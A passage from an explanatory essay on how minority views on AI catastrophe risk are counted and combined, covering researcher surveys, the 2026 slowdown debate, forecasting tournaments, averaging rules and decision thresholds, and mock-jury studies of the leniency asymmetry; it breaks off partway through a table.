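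AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

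Whether the worried were a majority depends on how high an estimate must be to count as a warning. They outnumbered the rest by 51 to 49 if the threshold is 10%, but made up about a quarter if it is 25%.

The narrow majority could also reflect who replied. The true share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 41% if they were one and a half times as likely to answer as the others, and about 61% if the others were one and a half times as likely to answer. Tests of the 2023 survey found that most groups of invitees had replied at similar rates, but the opinions of people who never answered are unknown. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

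Despite concern about extinction, respondents did not agree on what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, so there was no majority view to dissent from. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

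Smaller polls from autumn 2026 suggest that researchers were still divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers Cybernews questioned between 1 and 9 October wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Including people who would stop development altogether can raise the total, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in that poll put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 60% to 80%, while others thought it low or refused to estimate it.

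Whether a person's estimate of AI risk is high or low can depend on the audience. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their average estimate was 50.5%. A researcher who put the risk at 20% would have been well above the median among the researchers surveyed in 2023, but well below the average at the event.

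### Governments turn to competition

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. The next month, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Trump also signed orders to limit regulation by individual states, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

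According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr in September 2026, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. AI Impacts collected the answers to its December 2024 survey during that period. Researchers' median estimate of extinction risk had doubled to 10% shortly before the American government turned away from the subject.

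### July to November 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories think AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing development, since no company or country wants to slow down alone.

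The signatories asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, without deciding that it should be used. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed but commented that bad implementation could make things worse. The signatures also provide little evidence of what most employees think, because people who disagreed with the statement and people who never saw it are both absent from the list.

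On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that he released no documents and described no specific harm. He did have support, and his fear may not have been unusual, even though his decision to resign was. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), from the Los Angeles Times, quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. At least 22 elected leaders responded to Coxon within a day, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026).

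In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories with employee-like access, and that governments help companies and countries to coordinate. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on a slower pace, as Kalley Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, though they seemed to differ over what to do. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be".

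There are also minorities among those who warn about AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international halt to the development of more powerful AI, so Amodei's proposal is too weak for him. By November, Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that the world was within six months of a disaster that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which quotes him in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), calls the idea that AI could overthrow the government so soon an outlier. Most people in AI safety expected the extreme dangers to arrive in a few years.

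### The case against a slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown gave several reasons in September 2026. Trump denied the danger, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax" by telephone in front of a conference audience. He also argued that a slowdown would help China. But his administration showed some concern about risk. TVW reports that it had a voluntary arrangement for intelligence agencies to examine leading models before release.

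Jensen Huang called the fears "made up" and predictions of an apocalypse scientifically unfounded. He suggested that the laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. But he accepted that a company should slow down if it thought its systems were becoming uncontrollable.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected to coordination. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their products safe, and said Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, made the related argument that companies that want to avoid building superintelligence can simply agree not to build it, without demanding regulation in return.

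Much therefore depends on whether one company can usefully slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition makes this very hard. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, told developers that they were free to slow down but predicted that their competitors would not, which tends to support that view. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% but agrees with Sacks on this point. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he thinks that the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop unilaterally. A simple panel vote for or against coordinated pacing would group Irving with people who think the danger is imaginary.

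Other critics objected more to the effects of the precautions than to the claim that AI is dangerous. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, compared the laboratories' plan to a cartel. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supported independent testing for dangerous capabilities but opposed rules that would give established companies control over the most advanced AI. LeCun called centralised control of AI the biggest danger. These critics are on the reassuring side of the debate about the slowdown, because they think it would do too much harm, but on the warning side of the debate about the concentration of power.

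### Outnumbered and in power

In September 2026, the heads of four leading laboratories (Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk) favoured a slower pace, while the head of a fifth, Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Not everyone at Meta agreed with him, since Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, had signed the July statement. A tool for preserving dissent among the five heads would have protected Zuckerberg, because he was in the minority.

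He hardly needed it, because the president was on his side. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) describes Trump's approach to AI as "all gas, no brakes". The four executives had a majority in their own group but could not get the government help that Amodei wanted. Congress had not acted either. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes it as divided. Someone in the White House who agreed with Amodei would have been the dissenter who needed protection.

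The result among laboratory heads also depends on which laboratories are included. Chinese officials called the warnings "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* described demands for a slowdown as a way to contain China. If the heads of leading Chinese laboratories share that view, adding them to the five could turn the majority into a minority.

The American public was more worried than its president. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Optimists about AI in general were a majority among experts but a small minority among the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

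In November 2026, the Democrats won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

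That figure does not measure fear of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, which people oppose for their use of electricity and water. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), Giella reports that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. This figure is more direct, but it comes from a group that campaigns for AI safety. Before the election, Trump had threatened to veto Democratic bills, so from January 2027 a supporter of strict AI rules might be in the majority in Congress and still be unable to make law.

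### Who pays, and who profits

Each side accuses the other of serving commercial interests. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) claims that people and groups tied to the AI industry drove much of the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which became more common right after the resignation. The accounts involved included those of the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-backed political group.

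Johnston's evidence shows who spread the criticism more clearly than why they spread it. He searched for posts that attacked people who warn about AI, so he had no comparable sample of posts that supported them. Criticism would probably also have increased suddenly if critics were sincerely reacting to the week's biggest story. Johnston acknowledges that some prolific critics had no known ties to the industry and that well-funded groups promote warnings as well.

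The opposite accusation is that safety warnings serve the large laboratories. If governments decide that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few trusted companies, those companies lose their competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people to bring this about. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, objected that the industry must not choose its own inspectors. Other critics pointed to Anthropic's ties with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and might supply those inspectors.

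Alexander replies that many people who warn about AI risk have nothing to gain. Most researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey were academics, Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, and Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it does not settle whether the proposed rules would favour large companies, because people can sincerely support a law that only rich companies can afford to obey. Alexander's claim that outsiders are just as worried as insiders also needs qualifying. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers. The academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that AI progress would become explosive, although 20 of the 25 researchers counted the automation of AI research among the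 most severe and urgent risks.

A tool could give less weight to anyone with a financial interest. Applied evenly, that rule would discount Amodei, whose company might gain from regulation, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips needed for a faster build-up. It would also discount the laboratory employees who are most likely to see a danger first. Disclosing interests next to each dissent would lose less information. Accusations of financial interest also have a long history in climate science.

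### Minorities that are not minorities

People are often wrong about what their colleagues think. In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who work on language software, for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Their NLP Community Metasurvey, published as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, had 480 respondents. Of these, 327 belonged to the main target group, people with at least two recent publications in the field, and they made up about 5% of that group.

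One of the largest errors was about scale. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47% would agree. Most respondents were sceptics but thought opinion was almost evenly divided. On catastrophe, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They were a minority, but a department of 30 might have included about ten of them.

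Mistakes like these can silence a majority. Suppose six of the ten panel members privately want to delay a release, but each believes that only one other person agrees. All six may keep quiet, and the chair will report unanimous support. A secret ballot would show that most of the panel wants a delay. It would also reveal the majority view in a safety team where most members privately think a danger is overstated but are afraid to sound careless.

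Coxon described a similar pattern at the laboratories in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and he could have misjudged his colleagues, just as the NLP researchers misjudged theirs. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought it would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

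A tool that asks people whether they are in the minority will reproduce such errors. One of the minorities in DeliberationNBank, the collection of American opinions, was identified in this way. The same method would probably have classed many NLP researchers who were sceptical about scale in 2022 as a minority.

### Choosing the group and the year

The table gives the position of each side in the groups for which there is reasonable evidence.

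| Period | Reference group | Majority view | Minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80 senior AI researchers | Superintelligence is over 25 years away or will never come (92.5%) | It will come within 25 years (7.5%) |
| 2022 | NLP researchers | Did not agree that an AI disaster on the scale of nuclear war is plausible (64%) | Agreed that it is (36%) |
| October 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction risk is below 10% | It is 10% or more |
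| December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Extinction risk is 10% or more (51%) | It is below 10% (49%) |
| December 2024 | Published AI researchers | None on the best pace of development | Faster (34%), slower (34%), current (29%) |
| October 2025 | US adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity (53%) | Did not say so (47%) |
| September 2026 | Heads of five leading laboratories | Development should slow (four) | No coordinated slowdown (Zuckerberg) |
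| September 2026 | The White House | No slowdown | Little open dissent |
| November 2026 | People working on AI safety | Extreme dangers are probably a few years away | They could come within months |

Suppose that in 2023 a company had reserved two of the ten seats on its panel for whichever view on extinction risk was less common among published AI researchers, with 10% as the dividing line. Both seats would have gone to people who put the risk at 10% or more. If the company had reassigned the seats using the December 2024 survey, both would have gone to people who put the risk below 10%, because that view was less common by two percentage points. Nine in ten invitees did not answer that survey.

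The company could have moved the seats just as easily by changing which group it counted. In September 2026, opponents of a coordinated slowdown would have received the seats if the company had counted laboratory heads, and supporters would have received them if it had counted White House officials. The rule passes the swap test in every case, since it always protects whoever is outnumbered. But a manager who wanted the product released could choose to count laboratory heads, and one who wanted it delayed could choose White House officials, without changing the rule.

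## Forecasts of AI catastrophe: how averaging treats each minority

Once an organisation has chosen whose views to count, it still has to combine them. A company might ask 20 forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and give its chief executive a single average. The averaging rule determines how far a minority can move that number. The shift changes her decision only if it moves the average across the probability at which she would act.

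The 20 estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and test predictions, has twice asked people with very different estimates of AI risk to debate them, and hardly anyone changed their estimates either time.

### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers to humanity, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. About half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. The rest were specialists, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks.

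*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, describes how the forecasts were made. Superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated and forecast again.

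The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), they tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted what other participants would forecast. A dissenter could earn this bonus without changing her own forecast. For example, she could put the risk at 20% and still be paid if she correctly predicted that the typical superforecaster would say 0.4%.

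The groups' median estimates for 2100 were far apart. "Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions instead of weighing evidence methodically, especially on questions so distant that they won't face embarrassment for being wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated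 how worried everyone else was.

Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also blamed the format, describing slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous team-mates. 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the opinion of a particular group, and not necessarily that of AI experts in general.

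### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and only one subject, AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, had a median of 0.12%. Existential catastrophes include extinction and collapses from which humanity never recovers.

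The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20, so most of the dispute would probably outlast the decade. Neither side moved much towards the other during the project. The journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), presents the project as a study of the method's limits.

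The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how soon such harm could happen.

### What happened to the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and specialists 24.6%. They were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists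 8.6%.

This is some evidence for the warning side, since doubts about how powerful AI would become were one reason for low risk estimates. But the specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

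The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public to map the full range of opinion about AI's future (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). By the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than its experts. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Both groups still seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would be those that take a person about three and a half hours, but METR reported a figure of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

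The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could therefore agree about the risk in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates, because they expect different rates of progress.

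Most of these published figures are medians. On a panel of 101 people, the 50 with the highest estimates could double them without changing the median.

### Three ways to average

Suppose the company asks 20 forecasters for the probability that releasing its new model will lead to a disaster. In the warning version, 18 say 0.1% and two say 20%. In the reassurance version, 18 say 20% and two say 0.1%.

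The *mean* is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of forecasters. In the warning version it is (18 × 0.1% + 2 × 20%) / 20 = 2.09%.

The *median* is the middle estimate when the estimates are listed in order. With 20 forecasters, it is halfway between the tenth and eleventh estimates, which are both 0.1% in the warning version.

The *geometric mean of odds* first converts each probability into odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A forecast of 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. The rule then multiplies all 20 odds together, takes the twentieth root and converts the result *o* back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). In the warning version, the combined odds are about 0.00174, or a probability of about 0.17%.

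| | Warning version (18 say 0.1%, two say 20%) | Reassurance version (18 say 20%, two say 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's estimate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Mean | 2.09% | 18.01% |
| Median | 0.1% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 12.6% |

The two dissenters move the mean by 1.99 percentage points in both versions. This multiplies the estimate by about 21 in the warning version but cuts it by only a tenth in the reassurance version. With the geometric mean of odds, the two pairs have equal proportional effects, since the warning pair multiplies the majority's odds by 1.74 and the reassuring pair divides them by 1.74. Neither pair changes the median.

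All three rules treat all forecasters equally and would pass a swap test. They differ in what they preserve when the two sides change places. The mean preserves the distance in percentage points, while the geometric rule preserves the ratio of the odds.

There is a good argument for using the mean. If the chief executive thinks each of the 20 forecasters is equally likely to be right, she should see a one in ten chance that the true figure is 20%, which alone adds two percentage points to the probability she should use. The warning pair has so much influence because even a small chance that the risk is large adds considerably to the overall risk.

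The geometric rule is better suited to cases where all 20 are trying to measure the same thing and tend to be wrong by some multiple. One person's answer might be five times too high and another's five times too low. The mean of such answers is usually too high, because the overestimates add more than the underestimates take away. The argument for the median is that a few careless or dishonest answers cannot move it far. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the median forecast in the tournament was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, although this applies only to the questions that already had answers.

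### When a minority changes the decision

The chief executive needs to know whether the combined estimate is high enough to justify a precaution. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. If a month's delay costs the company $10 million and the disaster would cost $1 billion, the threshold is 1%. If the delay costs $150 million, the threshold is 15%.

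At a 1% threshold, the majority in the warning version would release the model, since its estimate is 0.1%. The two dissenters raise the mean to 2.09%, so a company using the mean would delay. They don't change the decision under the other two rules. In the reassurance version, the two dissenters don't change the decision under any of the three rules, because all the combined estimates stay far above 1%.

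With a 15% threshold, the warning pair cannot change the decision under any rule, but the reassuring pair lowers the geometric estimate to 12.6%. The company then releases a model that 18 of its 20 forecasters think has a one in five chance of causing a disaster. Under the mean, the estimate is 18.01% and the company delays.

If each of the 20 forecasters says either 0.1% or 20%, we can also compare the rules by how many forecasters each side needs to get its way.

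| Threshold and rule | Forecasters needed to bring about a delay | Forecasters needed to bring about a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, mean | 1 | 20 |
| 1%, geometric mean of odds | 9 | 12 |
| 1%, median | 10 | 11 |
| 15%, mean | 15 | 6 |
| 15%, geometric mean of odds | 19 | 2 |
| 15%, median | 11 | 10 |

One forecaster who says 20% lifts the mean above a 1% threshold when the other 19 say 0.1%. Under the geometric rule, two who say 0.1% pull the group forecast below a 15% threshold when the other 18 say 20%. The median comes close to a simple majority vote at either threshold.

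Each rule has a break-even threshold at which the two sides need equal numbers. This is the rule's estimate from ten forecasters on each side, about 10% for the mean and 1.6% for the geometric mean of odds. A rule helps people who warn if the threshold is below its break-even point, and people who reassure if it is above. A tilt towards caution therefore comes from a low threshold combined with the averaging rule. If a company's delays are very expensive compared with the harm they prevent, its threshold will be high, and choosing the mean would not produce that tilt.

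The threshold is usually low for catastrophes because *L* is so large. It can be so low that the minority's forecasts don't change the decision. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the delay still costs $10 million, the threshold is 0.01%, so even the 18 who say 0.1% should want a delay.

But *C*/*L* is the right threshold only if the precaution would remove all of the risk. If a month of testing would remove a third of it, the company should compare *C* with a third of *p* × *L*, and the 1% threshold becomes 3%. The warning pair then no longer brings about a delay, even under the mean. Lost benefits of AI can also count as a cost. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, and the more growth she expects, the higher her threshold.

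Some organisations set a fixed threshold instead of calculating one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". If the 20 forecasters' estimates covered five years, neither pair of dissenters would change the decision at that threshold under any of the three rules.

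### Should two people be able to decide?

A manager who wanted to release the model could fairly object that one person in 20 should not be able to delay it by writing down a large number. If the threshold for a delay were 3%, a lone forecaster who honestly believed 20% would raise the mean to only about 1.1%, which is too low to delay the release. But she could raise the mean to 4.6% and force a delay by claiming to believe 90%.

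Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in 2026. They argue that nobody has a validated method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, so the probabilities make vague fears look more precise than they are. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, not just add the figure to an average. They also argue that when a government restricts people's freedom because of a forecast, it must be able to justify the forecast to them. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

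Their objection applies to very low estimates too. If nobody has a sound method for arriving at 20%, nobody has one for arriving at 0.1% either. The company must still release the model or hold it back, and when neither number is reliable, the right choice depends on which side has to prove its case.

Extreme estimates can also push policy away from caution. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. Both 0.1% and 1 in 15 million mean "extremely unlikely". But if the two reassuring forecasters had written "1 in 15 million" instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 12.6% to 5.2%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 18%. A single answer of exactly zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other 19 people said.

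### What track records can settle

One reply is to give more weight to forecasters whose track records show they are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Forecasters who regularly give a 20% chance to things that almost never happen would lose influence, and so would those who give a 0.1% chance to things that happen often.

This works for events that happen often enough to count, but badly for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose the chief executive starts out thinking the 20% and 0.1% forecasts are equally likely to be right, and the century passes without a disaster. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the others gave it 80%, so her confidence in the sceptics should rise from 50% to 99.9/(99.9 + 80), or about 56%.

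Scores on short-term questions could be a substitute if they were related to beliefs about the long term, but so far the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. A company that weighted people by those scores would therefore have little reason to expect its estimate of AI risk to rise or fall.

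The choice of questions used to score forecasters could still favour one side. Scoring them only on AI progress would have favoured the specialists, who gave higher estimates. Scoring them on how well they predicted one another's forecasts would have favoured lower estimates, because the people best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Questions about rare events also reward anyone who always predicts that nothing will happen. A simple formula that assumed no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters on the 38 questions, partly because many of them were about unlikely events that did not occur.

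Smaller disasters may provide a better test. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance of AI causing a disaster on the largest scale by 2050 at less than 5%. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks these could provide information about the larger ones.

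The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes a similar question on whether AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the superforecasters were the more worried group on this question. Both groups placed half of their probability before 2035, so a track record could begin to accumulate within a decade. That record would be weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can expect many AI accidents and still believe that people would respond before anything worse happened.

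### Publishing every estimate

The other reply is to stop relying on one number. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, gives each member's estimate next to the combined figure. For a natural pandemic that kills at least a million people within ten years, the six estimates were 30%, 25%, 24%, 28%, 10% and 21.6%. The combined figure was 22%, the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is closely related to the geometric mean of odds. A reader can see that five people roughly agreed and one gave a much lower answer, and can ask that person why. With a full list, the chief executive would see that the warning version has two clusters of opinion and that nobody believes 2.09%.

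Readers can still pick whichever number they like from a published list. The tournament's report gave both groups' medians for extinction from AI, but IDM mentions only the 3%, which is about eight times the 0.38% that *The Economics of p(doom)* uses in its "Superforecasters" scenario. Combined forecasts from different sources also disagree, some by more than a factor of ten, according to the online essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*. Its writer trusts none of them and offers a personal estimate of 50% for AI.

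A report can also misdescribe what survey figures mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) corrected how it described the results of a question about the pace of AI progress. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description of that progress, but the institute at first presented their answers as probabilities. A panellist who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 25%, and that answer would not mean they saw a 25% chance of rapid progress.

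Even with an accurate list, the chief executive still has to decide what to do. If she delays whenever anyone gives a figure above 1%, a single estimate of 2% would be enough, so the warning side would have more influence than it would under the mean. She could first test the model for a week with internet access switched on, then ask all 20 forecasters again before choosing between releasing it and holding it back for a month. A week of testing would be much less disruptive than a month's delay, so a much lower probability would justify it.

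## Criminal juries: a standard of proof that helps one minority

Jurors in a criminal trial, like the chief executive, have to act on a probability they cannot check, but the law gives them an action threshold. They may convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a juror should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Most civil cases, such as disputes over debts, require only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than false.

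Every juror has an equal right to speak and one vote. Yet psychologists using mock juries, in which volunteers hear a simulated trial and try to agree on a verdict, have found that a faction favouring acquittal tends to win more often than a faction of the same size favouring conviction. This pattern is known as the leniency asymmetry. According to *a jury of one*, minorities convince their colleagues more easily when they argue for acquittal than when they argue for conviction.

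### The 1988 experiments

In *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, MacCoun and Kerr (1988) combined the results of earlier studies and found the asymmetry reliable across a variety of experimental settings. They then ran two experiments to find its cause.

Mock jurors are typically college students, who might be unusually lenient. The first experiment therefore compared students with people from the surrounding community, in groups of four that began split two against two so that neither side had an advantage in numbers. The asymmetry was about as large in both populations.

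The second experiment varied the standard of proof, giving some participants the reasonable-doubt instruction and others the preponderance instruction. Everyone stated a preferred verdict. Some then deliberated in groups that began split 2 to 2, while others worked alone and came up with arguments for each verdict. The groups showed a significant asymmetry in favour of acquittal under the reasonable-doubt instruction, but neither side had an advantage under the preponderance instruction.

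The people who worked alone help to rule out the explanation that arguments for acquittal are simply easier to think of. If they were, these people should have become more lenient too, but only members of the groups did. Perhaps a high standard of proof has most effect when somebody invokes it aloud, by telling the others that a doubt they had privately dismissed is a reason to acquit.

### How equal influence can favour one side

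A simple model shows why the standard matters even if all jurors are equally persuasive. Suppose four jurors talk until each adopts the group's average estimate of the probability of guilt.

If conviction requires a 91% probability of guilt, jurors who favour conviction can be at most 9 percentage points above the threshold, while jurors who favour acquittal can be as much as 91 points below it. Suppose two jurors put the probability at 97% and two put it at 70%. If all four adopt the average, 83.5%, they acquit, even though the two who favoured acquittal thought the defendant was probably guilty.

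If the threshold is 50%, there is as much room above it as below. Two jurors at 70% and two at 30% average 50%, so neither side has an advantage. Each opinion has the same weight as before, but the threshold is no longer near one end of the scale.

### An earlier test that failed

MacCoun had already tested this explanation, without success, in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof* (1984). He played students a 38-minute trial of a man accused of stealing a car. The man's fingerprints were in the car, but he said he had left them while repainting it for his employer. MacCoun had adjusted the evidence in pilot studies to make the case close, and 52.6% of the students favoured conviction before they deliberated. He had to discard the answers of 131 others because of a typing error that made 20 years in prison the minimum sentence instead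 of the maximum.

The students deliberated in 87 groups of two to four people. Of these, 30% convicted, 47% acquitted and 23% could not agree. Among the groups of four, 52 began divided:

| Starting votes | Standard of proof | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
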